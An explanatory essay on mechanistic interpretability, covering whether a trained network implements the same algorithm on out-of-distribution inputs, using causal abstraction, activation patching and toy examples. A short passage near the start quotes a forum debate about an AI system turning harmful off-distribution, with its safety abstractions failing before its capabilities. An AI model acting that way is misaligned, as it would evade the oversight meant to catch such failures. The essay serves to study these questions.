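# Whether a trained neural network implements the same algorithm on out-of-distribution inputs

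## What does it mean to ask whether a network runs the same algorithm on new inputs?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training on examples adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones, and the weights normally stay fixed afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained network gets from an input to an output. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the field's aim as finding the internal components that cause a given behaviour. Researchers often report what they find as an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure with intermediate results, rather than just a mapping from inputs to outputs.

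Researchers usually identify the algorithm a network runs by studying it on inputs that resemble the training data. The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples came, along with their frequencies. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution never or almost never produces inputs of its kind; otherwise it is in-distribution (ID). A network that runs the reported algorithm on ID inputs may not run it on OOD inputs.

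A trained network's weights do not change between inputs, so it computes a single fixed function. A full list of its multiplications and additions holds for every input, and in that trivial sense the network always does the same thing. But the list explains very little. In this question, "algorithm" means a much shorter description that leaves out most of the arithmetic, and such a description can be true of some inputs and false of others. Similarly, a program that begins with an if-statement has the same code on every run, but may sort a list on one run and reverse it on the next.

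Trained networks can contain such branches. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on a task with two cues. One cue required the network to copy a token (a word or piece of a word) from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the trained networks, switching off components showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Each network's weights were the same under both cues, but describing the network as copying would have been correct for only one of them.

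We want the shorter description mostly for prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that observers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want a compact account of what it would do elsewhere. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, similarly hold that any scientific theory should have consequences beyond the observations that prompted it.

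Success in training does not by itself show that a network runs the same algorithm on new inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses "underspecification" to mean that one training procedure could return many different networks that do about equally well on the training distribution. Those networks may still behave differently on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats OOD performance as underspecified by definition, because the training loss is computed only from in-distribution examples.

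This question is the weak point in using interpretability to judge how a system will behave in untested conditions. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that harmless behaviour in training gives some reassurance but no guarantee that the system will act the same way off-distribution. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the missing knowledge to the engineering tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify where it may fail.

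The forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* quotes an optimistic argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that training can only make those parts of a network intelligent that do something during training, so a competent but harmful action on a new input must use a "code path" that already ran in training, under different conditions. One commenter adds that any working machinery must already be at work on the training distribution, and that in some sense it does the same thing after deployment. Otherwise, the commenter argues, interpretability would have little hope of catching out-of-distribution failures in advance. But the commenter denies that the machinery must therefore serve the same goal on new inputs. Another participant objects that a network relies on many abstractions, and that those which keep it well-behaved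 may break down sooner than those which keep it capable. Both sides could be right, since familiar parts can receive unfamiliar values or combine in ways that training never required.

The question here is about one network on many inputs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) addresses the related question of whether a finding about one network applies to other networks, but a result on either question does not settle the other.

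### Circuits and how researchers test them

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. Information passes between heads and blocks through the residual stream, a shared channel that each one reads from and adds its output to.

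Some heads have roles that are easy to state. Trott's examples include the 1-back head, which attends to the previous token, and the induction head, which helps the network find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If A B C D appears in the input and A B C appears again later, a network with working induction heads will tend to predict D.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given behaviour. Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) and seeing how the network's output changes. The replacement can be zeros, an average over some dataset, or the component's activation on another input. The last of these is called activation patching. Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound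 classifier on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one early module with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. This is good evidence that the module carries information that decides between these two recordings, but weak evidence about what the module does with, say, a sound from no category in the training set.

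Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit run alone matches the full network on a stated set of inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and observe the change in output. The score depends on choices such as whether they ablate whole components or single connections, and what they put in their place. A score of 1 would mean that the circuit reproduces the network's effect in full. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 0.20 for a circuit on one type of misleading sentence and 3.48 on another. The second score also indicates a poor match, because the circuit alone had more than three times the full network's effect.

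Every one of these tests uses a particular set of inputs. Geiger and colleagues warn that an intermediate variable found inside a network might exist only on the narrow range of inputs researchers used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) distinguishes two ways to check a circuit on new data. Researchers can run the old circuit on the shifted data and see whether it still performs, or they can search for a circuit afresh on that data and see whether they find the same structure. For the present question, the old circuit's agreement with the full network matters more than its accuracy. If both give the same wrong answer on a new input, the circuit has failed at the task but may still describe the network correctly.

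### Ways for an input to be new

"Out-of-distribution" covers several situations that put different kinds of strain on an algorithm.

An input may combine familiar parts in a new way. For example, a language model might handle a task well in English and write fluent Swahili, but have had no training examples of the task in Swahili. Biderman and colleagues cite studies that found networks combine concepts systematically only when the concepts appeared in diverse contexts during training.

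A new input may be longer than any in training. Suppose that in training, an attention head always finds the right token ten places back. It could be counting ten places or matching content, and we can't tell which until a longer input puts the token at a different distance.

The surface form of an input can change while the task stays the same. Geiger and colleagues mention the task of judging whether a price lies between two others. Stating the prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars doesn't change the comparison, but the network has to convert the new notation into whatever internal quantities its comparison step uses.

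On other inputs, rules that agreed in training disagree. Li and colleagues constructed an example by training networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property, so counting the parentheses and checking the nesting gave identical answers. The string "))((" has equal numbers but is not properly nested, so a network that counts would accept it and one that checks nesting would reject it.

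The last kind of novelty is an internal state that no input would produce, which an experimenter can create by patching an activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens with a geometrical example. The natural states for some category fill a disc of radius r in the plane. A patch combines the horizontal coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at its top edge. The patched state is r√2 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc even though both of its coordinates came from natural states.

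Such a departure can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the state by a matrix W, and the added part v satisfies Wv = 0, the result is the same as it would be without v. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates hidden pathways, which may even yield the output that the experimenter predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that, without a method for telling harmless departures from pernicious ones, a successful intervention may not support a claim about the mechanism the network naturally uses. So the test for an algorithm can itself take the network out of distribution, even when all the inputs are familiar.

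### A network that returns its input

More than one algorithm can explain the same outputs. Suppose a network trained on the numbers 0 to 9 learns to return whatever number it receives. Both "return x" and "return the last digit of x" describe its behavior on those numbers perfectly, because a one-digit number is its own last digit.

Activation patching on training inputs alone does not distinguish the two rules, because replacing the internal state for 3 with the state for 7 changes the output from 3 to 7 under either rule.

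Suppose the network is now given 12. If it outputs 12, "return x" fits and "return the last digit" does not. If it outputs 2, the last-digit rule fits, but so does "return x" if the network misread its input. The part that registers the number may have taken in only the 2, which the rest of the network then returned. Outputs alone cannot distinguish these two explanations. Telling them apart requires looking inside the network, for instance to see whether it registers the 1 at all and, if so, where the 1 gets lost. Even then, people disagree about when such a loss counts as an error and when it is a step of a different rule.

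If the output is 7, neither rule fits as it stands. The network might still be returning x after misreading 12 as 7, but this explanation needs evidence beyond the output, because a hypothesis that allows any misreading is compatible with every possible output and so predicts nothing. The evidence could be an internal state for 12 that closely matches the usual state for 7 and has the same effects downstream.

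*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) discusses a similar task, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a network must learn to return binary numbers unchanged. The difficulty is getting it to treat the final digit as it treats the others. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes four ways for a simple network to learn this identity function, and they extrapolate differently. One uses a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at each digit position. Another in effect turns the binary digits into a single real number and fits a straight line, which works for numbers of any size. Because the training data are the same in each case, the difference on new inputs must come from the design.

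Four outcomes are possible when a network meets a new kind of input.

The same algorithm may apply to new inputs. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a solver sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs show the same relation, which is either "same" or "different". A natural algorithm judges whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two judgments. If a solver who learned the task on shapes and faces now sees a pair of arrows, and correctly judges whether they match, the solver can compare the two judgments as before.

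A network may run the same algorithm on new inputs but with wrong intermediate values. For example, an unequal pair might produce the internal state that an equal pair normally produces. The comparison step would then run as usual and give the wrong answer, as with the misread 12.

Another mechanism may take over on new inputs. Some of the networks that Li and colleagues trained judged the OOD strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong and these networks classified familiar strings almost perfectly. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) makes the broader claim that a shift in the data causes rerouting, in which the circuit for a category changes or the circuits for different categories collapse onto each other. This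 seems too strong as a general claim, because an unchanged circuit can also carry a wrong value.

It may also be that no simple description fits. The toy network might return 7 for 12, 1 for 13 and 7 again for 14, with no pattern that can be stated more briefly than a list of the answers. This outcome is a matter of degree. An algorithm with enough exceptions can match any behaviour, including the misreadings, and under a strict definition of implementation, the network implements the version with exceptions. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler, less accurate algorithm may still be the better one to ascribe to the network, perhaps because simpler ascriptions tend to predict more.

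## What does it take for a network to implement an algorithm?

On the usual view, a network implements an algorithm if some of its internal states play the role of the algorithm's intermediate results. The theory of causal abstraction makes this criterion precise enough to test. Geiger and colleagues propose it as a general account of when a system, such as a brain or a neural network, carries out a computation.

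### Causal models and the maps between them

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from certain other variables. To run the model, we start with the variables that depend on no others, then compute the rest in order of dependence. We can write both an algorithm and a neural network in this form, using one variable per neuron for the network.

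In Geiger and colleagues' two-pairs task, the goal is to decide whether two pairs of items show the same relation. In the simplest version, the items are four numbers, A1, A2, A3 and A4, each 0 or 1. A variable B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The answer C is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. We call this procedure the symbolic algorithm.

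An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant. If we hold B2 at 1 and run the model on 0, 0, 1, 0 again, C becomes 1, although the second pair still doesn't match. Interventions can distinguish procedures that give the same answers. A table of correct answers agrees with the symbolic algorithm on all sixteen inputs, but it has no B2 to hold fixed. An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have on some other input. Activation patching does this to a network.

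Now take a network L and an algorithm H (for "low-level" and "high-level"). One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left-hand side, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. On the right-hand side, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm and run that instead. Both routes must end in the same state, or in mathematical terms, running and mapping must commute.

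The condition would be much weaker without interventions. A neuron might accurately encode whether the first pair matches even though nothing downstream uses it. Reading that neuron would suggest that the network had computed B1. But changing it would not change the network's answer, whereas changing B1 in the algorithm always changes C.

The most direct way to meet the condition is a constructive abstraction, which gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule for reading the variable's value from that group. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. Each rule must be able to yield every value its variable can take, but it may be partial, meaning that it gives no value for some states of the group.

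Because the maps are partial, a claim that a network implements an algorithm applies only within a domain, which is the set of inputs and interventions the maps cover. The claim implies nothing outside that domain. "This network implements the symbolic algorithm" is therefore incomplete without a stated domain, much as "this bridge is safe" is incomplete without a stated load.

### A network that compares two pairs

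Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to show how the definition works. It has four inputs (x1 to x4), two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron after the inputs takes a weighted sum and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

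If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 0 and the other is the size of the difference. So h1 + h2 is the absolute difference within the first pair, which we can call a, and h3 + h4 is the absolute difference within the second pair, b. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron weights these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

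y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

An output of 0 means "same relation", and anything above 0 means "different relations".

We match the network to the symbolic algorithm by setting B1 to 1 if h1 and h2 are equal and to 0 if they aren't. We set B2 from h3 and h4 in the same way, and read C off the output. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

When every input is 0 or 1, a and b can only be 0 or 1 as well. If both are 0, the output is 0. If both are 1, the sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, so the output is again 0. If only one of them is 1, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The network is right each time. (The last two weights have to be negative. With +0.99, the output would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, which is the wrong answer.)

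Intervening on the network also has the same effect as intervening on the algorithm. On the input 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs match and the network's output is 0. If we replace h1 and h2 with their values from an input that begins 1, 0, then a becomes 1 while b stays at 0, and the output rises to 0.01. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets B1 to 0 while B2 stays at 1, and C changes from 1 to 0.

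The match covers only inputs of 0 and 1, because A1 to A4 take no other values, but the network can process any real numbers. The following calculation uses only Geiger and colleagues' weights, but it is not in their paper.

If exactly one pair matches, one difference is 0 and the output is 0.01 times the other, which is correctly above 0. If both pairs match, the output is correctly 0. If neither pair matches, the output should also be 0. When a is the larger difference, this holds as long as a − b ≤ 0.99(a + b), which simplifies to a ≤ 199b. If one difference is more than 199 times the other, the output is above 0, which means "different relations", even though the relation is the same because neither pair matches.

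| a | b | Output | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | same relation | same relation |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | different relations | different relations |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | same relation | same relation |
| 199 | 1 | 0 | same relation | same relation |
| 200 | 1 | 0.01 | different relations | same relation |

On whole numbers from 0 to 199, the symbolic algorithm therefore describes the network perfectly. On real numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the network is wrong on about one in 150 inputs, which a researcher might easily attribute to noise. Now suppose the first pair is drawn from 0 to 1,000 while the second stays between 0 and 1, as might happen after a change of units. The network is then wrong about 87% of the time.

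For any real inputs, h1 and h2 are equal exactly when x1 and x2 are, so the intermediate variables B1 and B2 can always be read correctly off the first hidden layer. An interchange intervention would expose the problem. If both differences in an input are 1, and the first pair's hidden state is replaced with one from a pair that differs by 200, the network's answer flips. Under the symbolic algorithm, the answer would not change, because both states mean "these two differ".

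On every real input, the network answers "same relation" if the larger difference is at most 199 times the smaller. The intermediate variables in this ratio test, a and b, are amounts, while those in the symbolic algorithm are yes-or-no values. The ratio test also describes how the network behaves in states that no input can produce. If an experimenter sets both h1 and h2 to 5, the symbolic reading of the first pair is "same" because h1 equals h2, but the later layers treat the pair as differing by 10. The ratio test predicts this correctly when a is read as h1 + h2.

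So the network runs the ratio test on all inputs and the symbolic algorithm on some. The mechanism and each neuron's role stay the same when the symbolic description fails. The two descriptions agree as long as the differences stay within a factor of 199 of each other, so the network's answers in that range cannot favour either description. Whether the answer for a = 200 and b = 1 is an error in running the symbolic algorithm or a correct run of the ratio test depends partly on whether a more general algorithm is preferable, which is a separate dispute.

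### Rotating the activation space

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the hand-built one, because training tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons and to make each neuron carry parts of several pieces. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained on the two-pairs task, in which researchers failed to match groups of neurons directly to B1 and B2. They found a match after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer, in which each neuron's activation is one coordinate.

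A small example shows why rotating the axes before patching helps. Suppose an algorithm uses two quantities, p and q, and one neuron carries p + q while another carries p − q. On an input with p = 1 and q = 2, the neurons have the values 3 and −1. On a second input, with p = 5 and q = 0, both have the value 5. If we copy the first neuron's value from the second input into the run on the first, the neurons have the values 5 and −1, which correspond to p = 2 and q = 3. The patch changes both quantities and sets neither to its value on the second input. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, p lies along one axis and q along the other. We can then replace p alone and rotate back, which gives the neurons the values 7 and 3, as they should be for p = 5 and q = 2.

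Geiger and colleagues call any reversible redescription of a model's variables a "translation"; rotation is a simple example. They define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation from a permitted class.

Much depends on what the class permits. In one of their examples, a circuit has a variable D1, which records whether the first pair matches, and a variable D2, which computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit outputs D2 and never uses D1. But D1 and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so the circuit's states correspond one-to-one with the states of the symbolic algorithm. Under that translation, the circuit implements the symbolic algorithm. Setting B1 to 0 then amounts to a strange operation on the circuit, in which we set D1 to 0 and also rewrite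 the function for D2 so that it ignores the first pair and gives 1 exactly when the second pair doesn't match.

Distributed alignment search looks for a translation between a trained network's internal state and an algorithm's variables by learning a rotation of the state at one layer. A researcher chooses the candidate algorithm, the layer, and how many dimensions of the rotated space to assign to each variable. For each of many pairs of inputs, a base and a source, the search rotates the layer's states, replaces the base's values in a variable's dimensions with the source's, and rotates back. The network then finishes its computation from the patched state. The matching intervention on the algorithm gives the target answer. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, while the network's weights stay fixed, to bring the patched network's answers as close as possible to the targets.

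Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's, measured on pairs held back from the search. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing would score about 50%. The hand-built network scores 100% for both B1 and B2 on all 256 pairings of its sixteen inputs. It would score about 99.3% on real numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and about 13% on the same kind of intervention after the change of units.

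Each new input therefore adds to the test both a case in which the network must give the algorithm's answer and a state to patch into every other input. Patching a state from an unfamiliar input into a familiar one can help locate a failure. If the patched network behaves as the algorithm predicts, the network has computed the variable for the unfamiliar input and stored it in the usual form, so the fault probably lies later in the computation.

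### Does every network implement every algorithm?

Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that a simple definition of implementation is too generous, because it implies that almost any physical object implements almost any computation. A rock, for instance, passes through a series of physical states as it warms up in the sun. If we pair the first of these with the first state in a program's run, the second with the second, and so on, the rock's history matches the run.

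David Chalmers replied that such a pairing covers only the sequence of states that occurred, and that an implementation must also match what would have happened from other states. He added that a computation's states have parts, and that each part needs its own counterpart in the physical system. Causal abstraction includes both requirements, since interventions test what would have happened from other states and each variable is matched to its own group of neurons (or of dimensions, after a translation).

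Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that these requirements still exclude very little if the translation can be any reversible function. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all finite strings of text do.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
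- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task, so its answers agree with the algorithm's on all the inputs.

Given these, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network for all interventions that use values an input or an earlier intervention of the same kind would produce.

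Roughly, the proof works because a hidden state that differs for every input contains enough information to reconstruct the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself, putting the value of any variable on its own axis and storing everything else on the spare axes. After an intervention on that axis, the reverse translation only has to find a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the hidden states and the rest of the network.

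Most of the assumptions seem mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different states, if we ignore numerical rounding. They concede that the third assumption can fail in theory, because the last layer of a language model may be too narrow to produce every possible answer.

The fifth assumption limits what the theorem implies for new inputs. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that disagree with the network on any input in the domain, so widening the domain can still rule out candidates. For example, if the network that returned its input in training returns 2 for 12, it can't be running "return x" without an internal misreading. But if the translation is unrestricted, every algorithm that matches the network's outputs across the whole domain counts as implemented, however wide the domain is, and examining the network's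 internals would add nothing to observing its outputs.

A translation might exist in theory but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn translations of three kinds and compared them. The first selects individual neurons, the second rotates the activation space, and the third uses a reversible neural network as a flexible non-linear map.

They first trained small networks on the two-pairs task, with each item a list of four numbers. One candidate algorithm used B1 and B2 as intermediate variables, and another used only B1. With rotations, both algorithms matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the network had finished using those variables before that layer. With the non-linear map, the match was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent evidence about where the network used the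 variables disappeared. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is the other name. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. Among the models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with the non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size, including the two that failed to learn it. The match was perfect for models with random weights and somewhat worse for the smallest models after full training.

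These random networks can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, and the experiments cover a case that the proof doesn't. The patched network gives correct answers that the network can't give alone, so the map must be supplying the missing computation.

Geiger and colleagues describe these results differently, writing that Sutter and colleagues found the required operations strikingly difficult to identify and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This description fits the results for one algorithm, the third candidate for the two-pairs task, which copies the first item into an intermediate variable and computes the answer from there. Its score stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it, because the hidden states do seem to contain the first item. For the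 other algorithms, the non-linear maps were learnable and worked on held-out inputs of the same kind, so trivial maps can be found in practice as well as in theory.

However, when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names in the name task and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. They conclude that generalisation should be crucial to this kind of analysis, since it may distinguish an understanding of the network from memorised patterns. The result also makes tests on unfamiliar inputs harder to interpret. If an algorithm stops matching a network on those inputs, the network may have changed what it does, or the map may have stopped translating correctly while the network carried on as before.

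### Counting the explanations of a small network

Rival explanations can also arise without overpowered maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, or nearly so, and looked only at individual neurons and groups of neurons, without any rotation. Each network learned a logic gate, a function from two yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. A typical gate was exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

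They searched in two directions. In the first, they started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might hold each algorithm's intermediate variables, accepting only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. In the second, they listed the circuits that exactly reproduce the full network's answers, then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate.

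In the basic set-up, a network matched 2.7 algorithms on average, each in almost three different places. A network had about 52 perfect circuits and about 107,000 interpretations of circuits. The last two figures are lower bounds, because the search skipped the densest circuits and ignored gates spread over several neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of these networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity.

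Méloux and colleagues trained 100 networks on randomly skewed distributions of the four possible inputs. The skew had no significant effect on how many algorithms matched, but it increased the number of circuits. Adding random noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but the total number of interpretations rose to about 285,000.

Some of this variety is superficial. Of 56 candidate algorithms for XOR, Méloux and colleagues list the four that match one example network. The first computes "not both" and "at least one" and requires both values to be true. The second computes their opposites, "both" and "neither", and requires both values to be false. These are the same procedure with the intermediate values relabelled, and they match the same neurons. The other two also rely on "both" and "at least one" (or their opposites) in the first hidden layer, then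 add a redundant step later. One could reasonably say that the search found one algorithm described in four ways.

The circuit interpretations include more serious conflicts. In one circuit from the same network, a single neuron can be interpreted as computing "not both" or "neither". The neuron evidently has three activation levels, for zero, one and two 1s among the inputs, and the interpretation depends on whether we count the middle level as low or high. Each interpretation is consistent with some interpretation of the rest of the circuit. Describing the neuron as counting the 1s would avoid the conflict, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no variables.

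These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not occur in large language models. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that had learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. This is some evidence that scale alone doesn't remove the problem, though those layers were only three neurons wide.

*Which Circuit is it?*, a series of posts from 2026, argues that testing subcircuits by their outputs doesn't single one out, even on inputs far outside the training data. A logic gate has only four proper inputs, but the network and its subcircuits also accept values such as 0.5 or −30, and two subcircuits that agree on the four might disagree on these. But two different subcircuits can also agree on every input. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the network answers "yes" if their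 sum is above 0. Either neuron alone has the same sign as the sum, so the subcircuit that keeps only the first and the one that keeps only the second both match the network on every input.

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that explanations need only help us predict and control a network, in which case having several may be harmless. This seems right for the two duplicate neurons, at least for predicting outputs, because the two circuits give the same output on every input. The view is less reassuring for the symbolic algorithm and the ratio test, which made the same predictions only until one difference exceeded 199 times the other.

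### Restricting the map

The usual reply to the triviality theorem is to restrict the permitted translations, most often to linear ones such as rotations. A rotation only chooses directions in the activation space, so it can't compute an algorithm's variables and can recover them only if the network already encodes them along some direction.

The experiments on Pythia give this reply some support. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. The most powerful non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, so its score couldn't distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as a good test's score should. Sutter and colleagues say that the result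 inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't formalise this intuition. They also note that the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

A separate reason to favour linear maps is that the rest of the network has to use the information. Each layer typically begins by taking weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in a single step. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar argument from neuroscience, where researchers treat information that a linear method can decode as readily available to other parts of the brain. If only a ten-layer map can extract a variable, the network's next layer may not be able to use it.

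The restriction assumes that networks store their variables along directions, or in flat subspaces with several dimensions. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, isn't always true. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat lists of symbols. Those networks used a vector's direction to encode a symbol's identity and its magnitude to encode the symbol's position in the list, so two symbols in different positions could lie along the same line. No rotation can separate identity from position in that case. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues see less support for the hypothesis, citing findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along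 a helix. Those shapes can still fit inside a flat subspace of a few dimensions, so whether they count against the hypothesis depends on how strictly we state it.

Allowing only linear maps also doesn't rule out the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. Selecting individual neurons is a special case of a linear map, in which the rotation leaves every axis where it was. Every match they found between an algorithm and a group of neurons is therefore still allowed, and other rotations can only add more. Choosing the simplest explanation would leave fewer, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

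Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition, under which a network implements every algorithm that some translation can match to it, but they argue that an implemented algorithm explains the network's behaviour well only if it helps predict what the network will do in new circumstances. They expect this to require that the variables be encoded in a form native to the network, so that the network can convert new inputs into the same form. Sometimes this form will be linear, but they think the right restriction on form may differ between kinds of system and kinds of task. Their proposal means that the choice of translation can be tested on new inputs. It relies on variables found on familiar data having some predictive value elsewhere, which has to be established by experiment.

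Restricting the map to be linear also affects how to interpret a failure. Suppose a rotation fitted on familiar inputs scores 98% on them and 60% on unfamiliar ones. The network may have stopped running the algorithm, or it may still be running it with a variable stored along a different direction, or in a curved shape that looked flat over the familiar range. Fitting a second rotation on the unfamiliar inputs can help distinguish these cases, since a high score would suggest that the variable is stored along a different direction. But each new fit is another opportunity for the map, rather than the network, to compute the answer. A sensible control is to fit the same kind of map, on the same inputs, to a network with random weights. If that score is just as high, the fit is no evidence that the trained network runs the algorithm.

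## When are two computations the same algorithm?

Whether a network runs the same algorithm on new inputs depends on what counts as the same algorithm. Causal abstraction can test whether a network implements a given algorithm, but not whether two algorithms that both pass are the same. Computer scientists disagree about when two ordinary programs implement the same algorithm, even though they can read every step.

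### From the same answers to the same parts

Several methods find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. The usual one, Euclid's algorithm, divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder. Starting from 21 and 8, it produces the remainders 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The last nonzero remainder, 1, is the answer. Euclid's original version uses subtraction. It subtracts 8 from 21 twice to reach 5, then does the same with 8 and 5, and continues until the two numbers are equal.

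Under the loosest standard, two methods are the same algorithm if they give the same output for every input. By this standard, both versions of Euclid's algorithm are the same as trying every number from 8 downwards.

A stricter standard requires the same intermediate results in the same order. Both versions of Euclid's algorithm produce 5, 3, 2 and 1, so they meet this standard if we ignore the extra values from subtraction.

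We could also require the same basic operations, with numbers of steps that grow in the same way. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this "strong equivalence" in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He held that a computer model explains a person's thinking only if it reaches the answers by the same steps, built from operations available to the mind. Response times are one source of evidence about whether the steps match. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm are not strongly equivalent, because for 1,000,000 and 1, one version takes a single division and the other 999,999 subtractions.

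The strictest standard is that the same parts do the same jobs, which for a neural network means the same neurons and attention heads.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and steps, and the implementation level covers its physical parts. Whether two computations have the same function is a question at the computational level, and whether they use the same parts is a question at the implementation level. The algorithmic level includes both intermediate results and basic operations, so comparing two computations at that level still requires choosing which of these must match.

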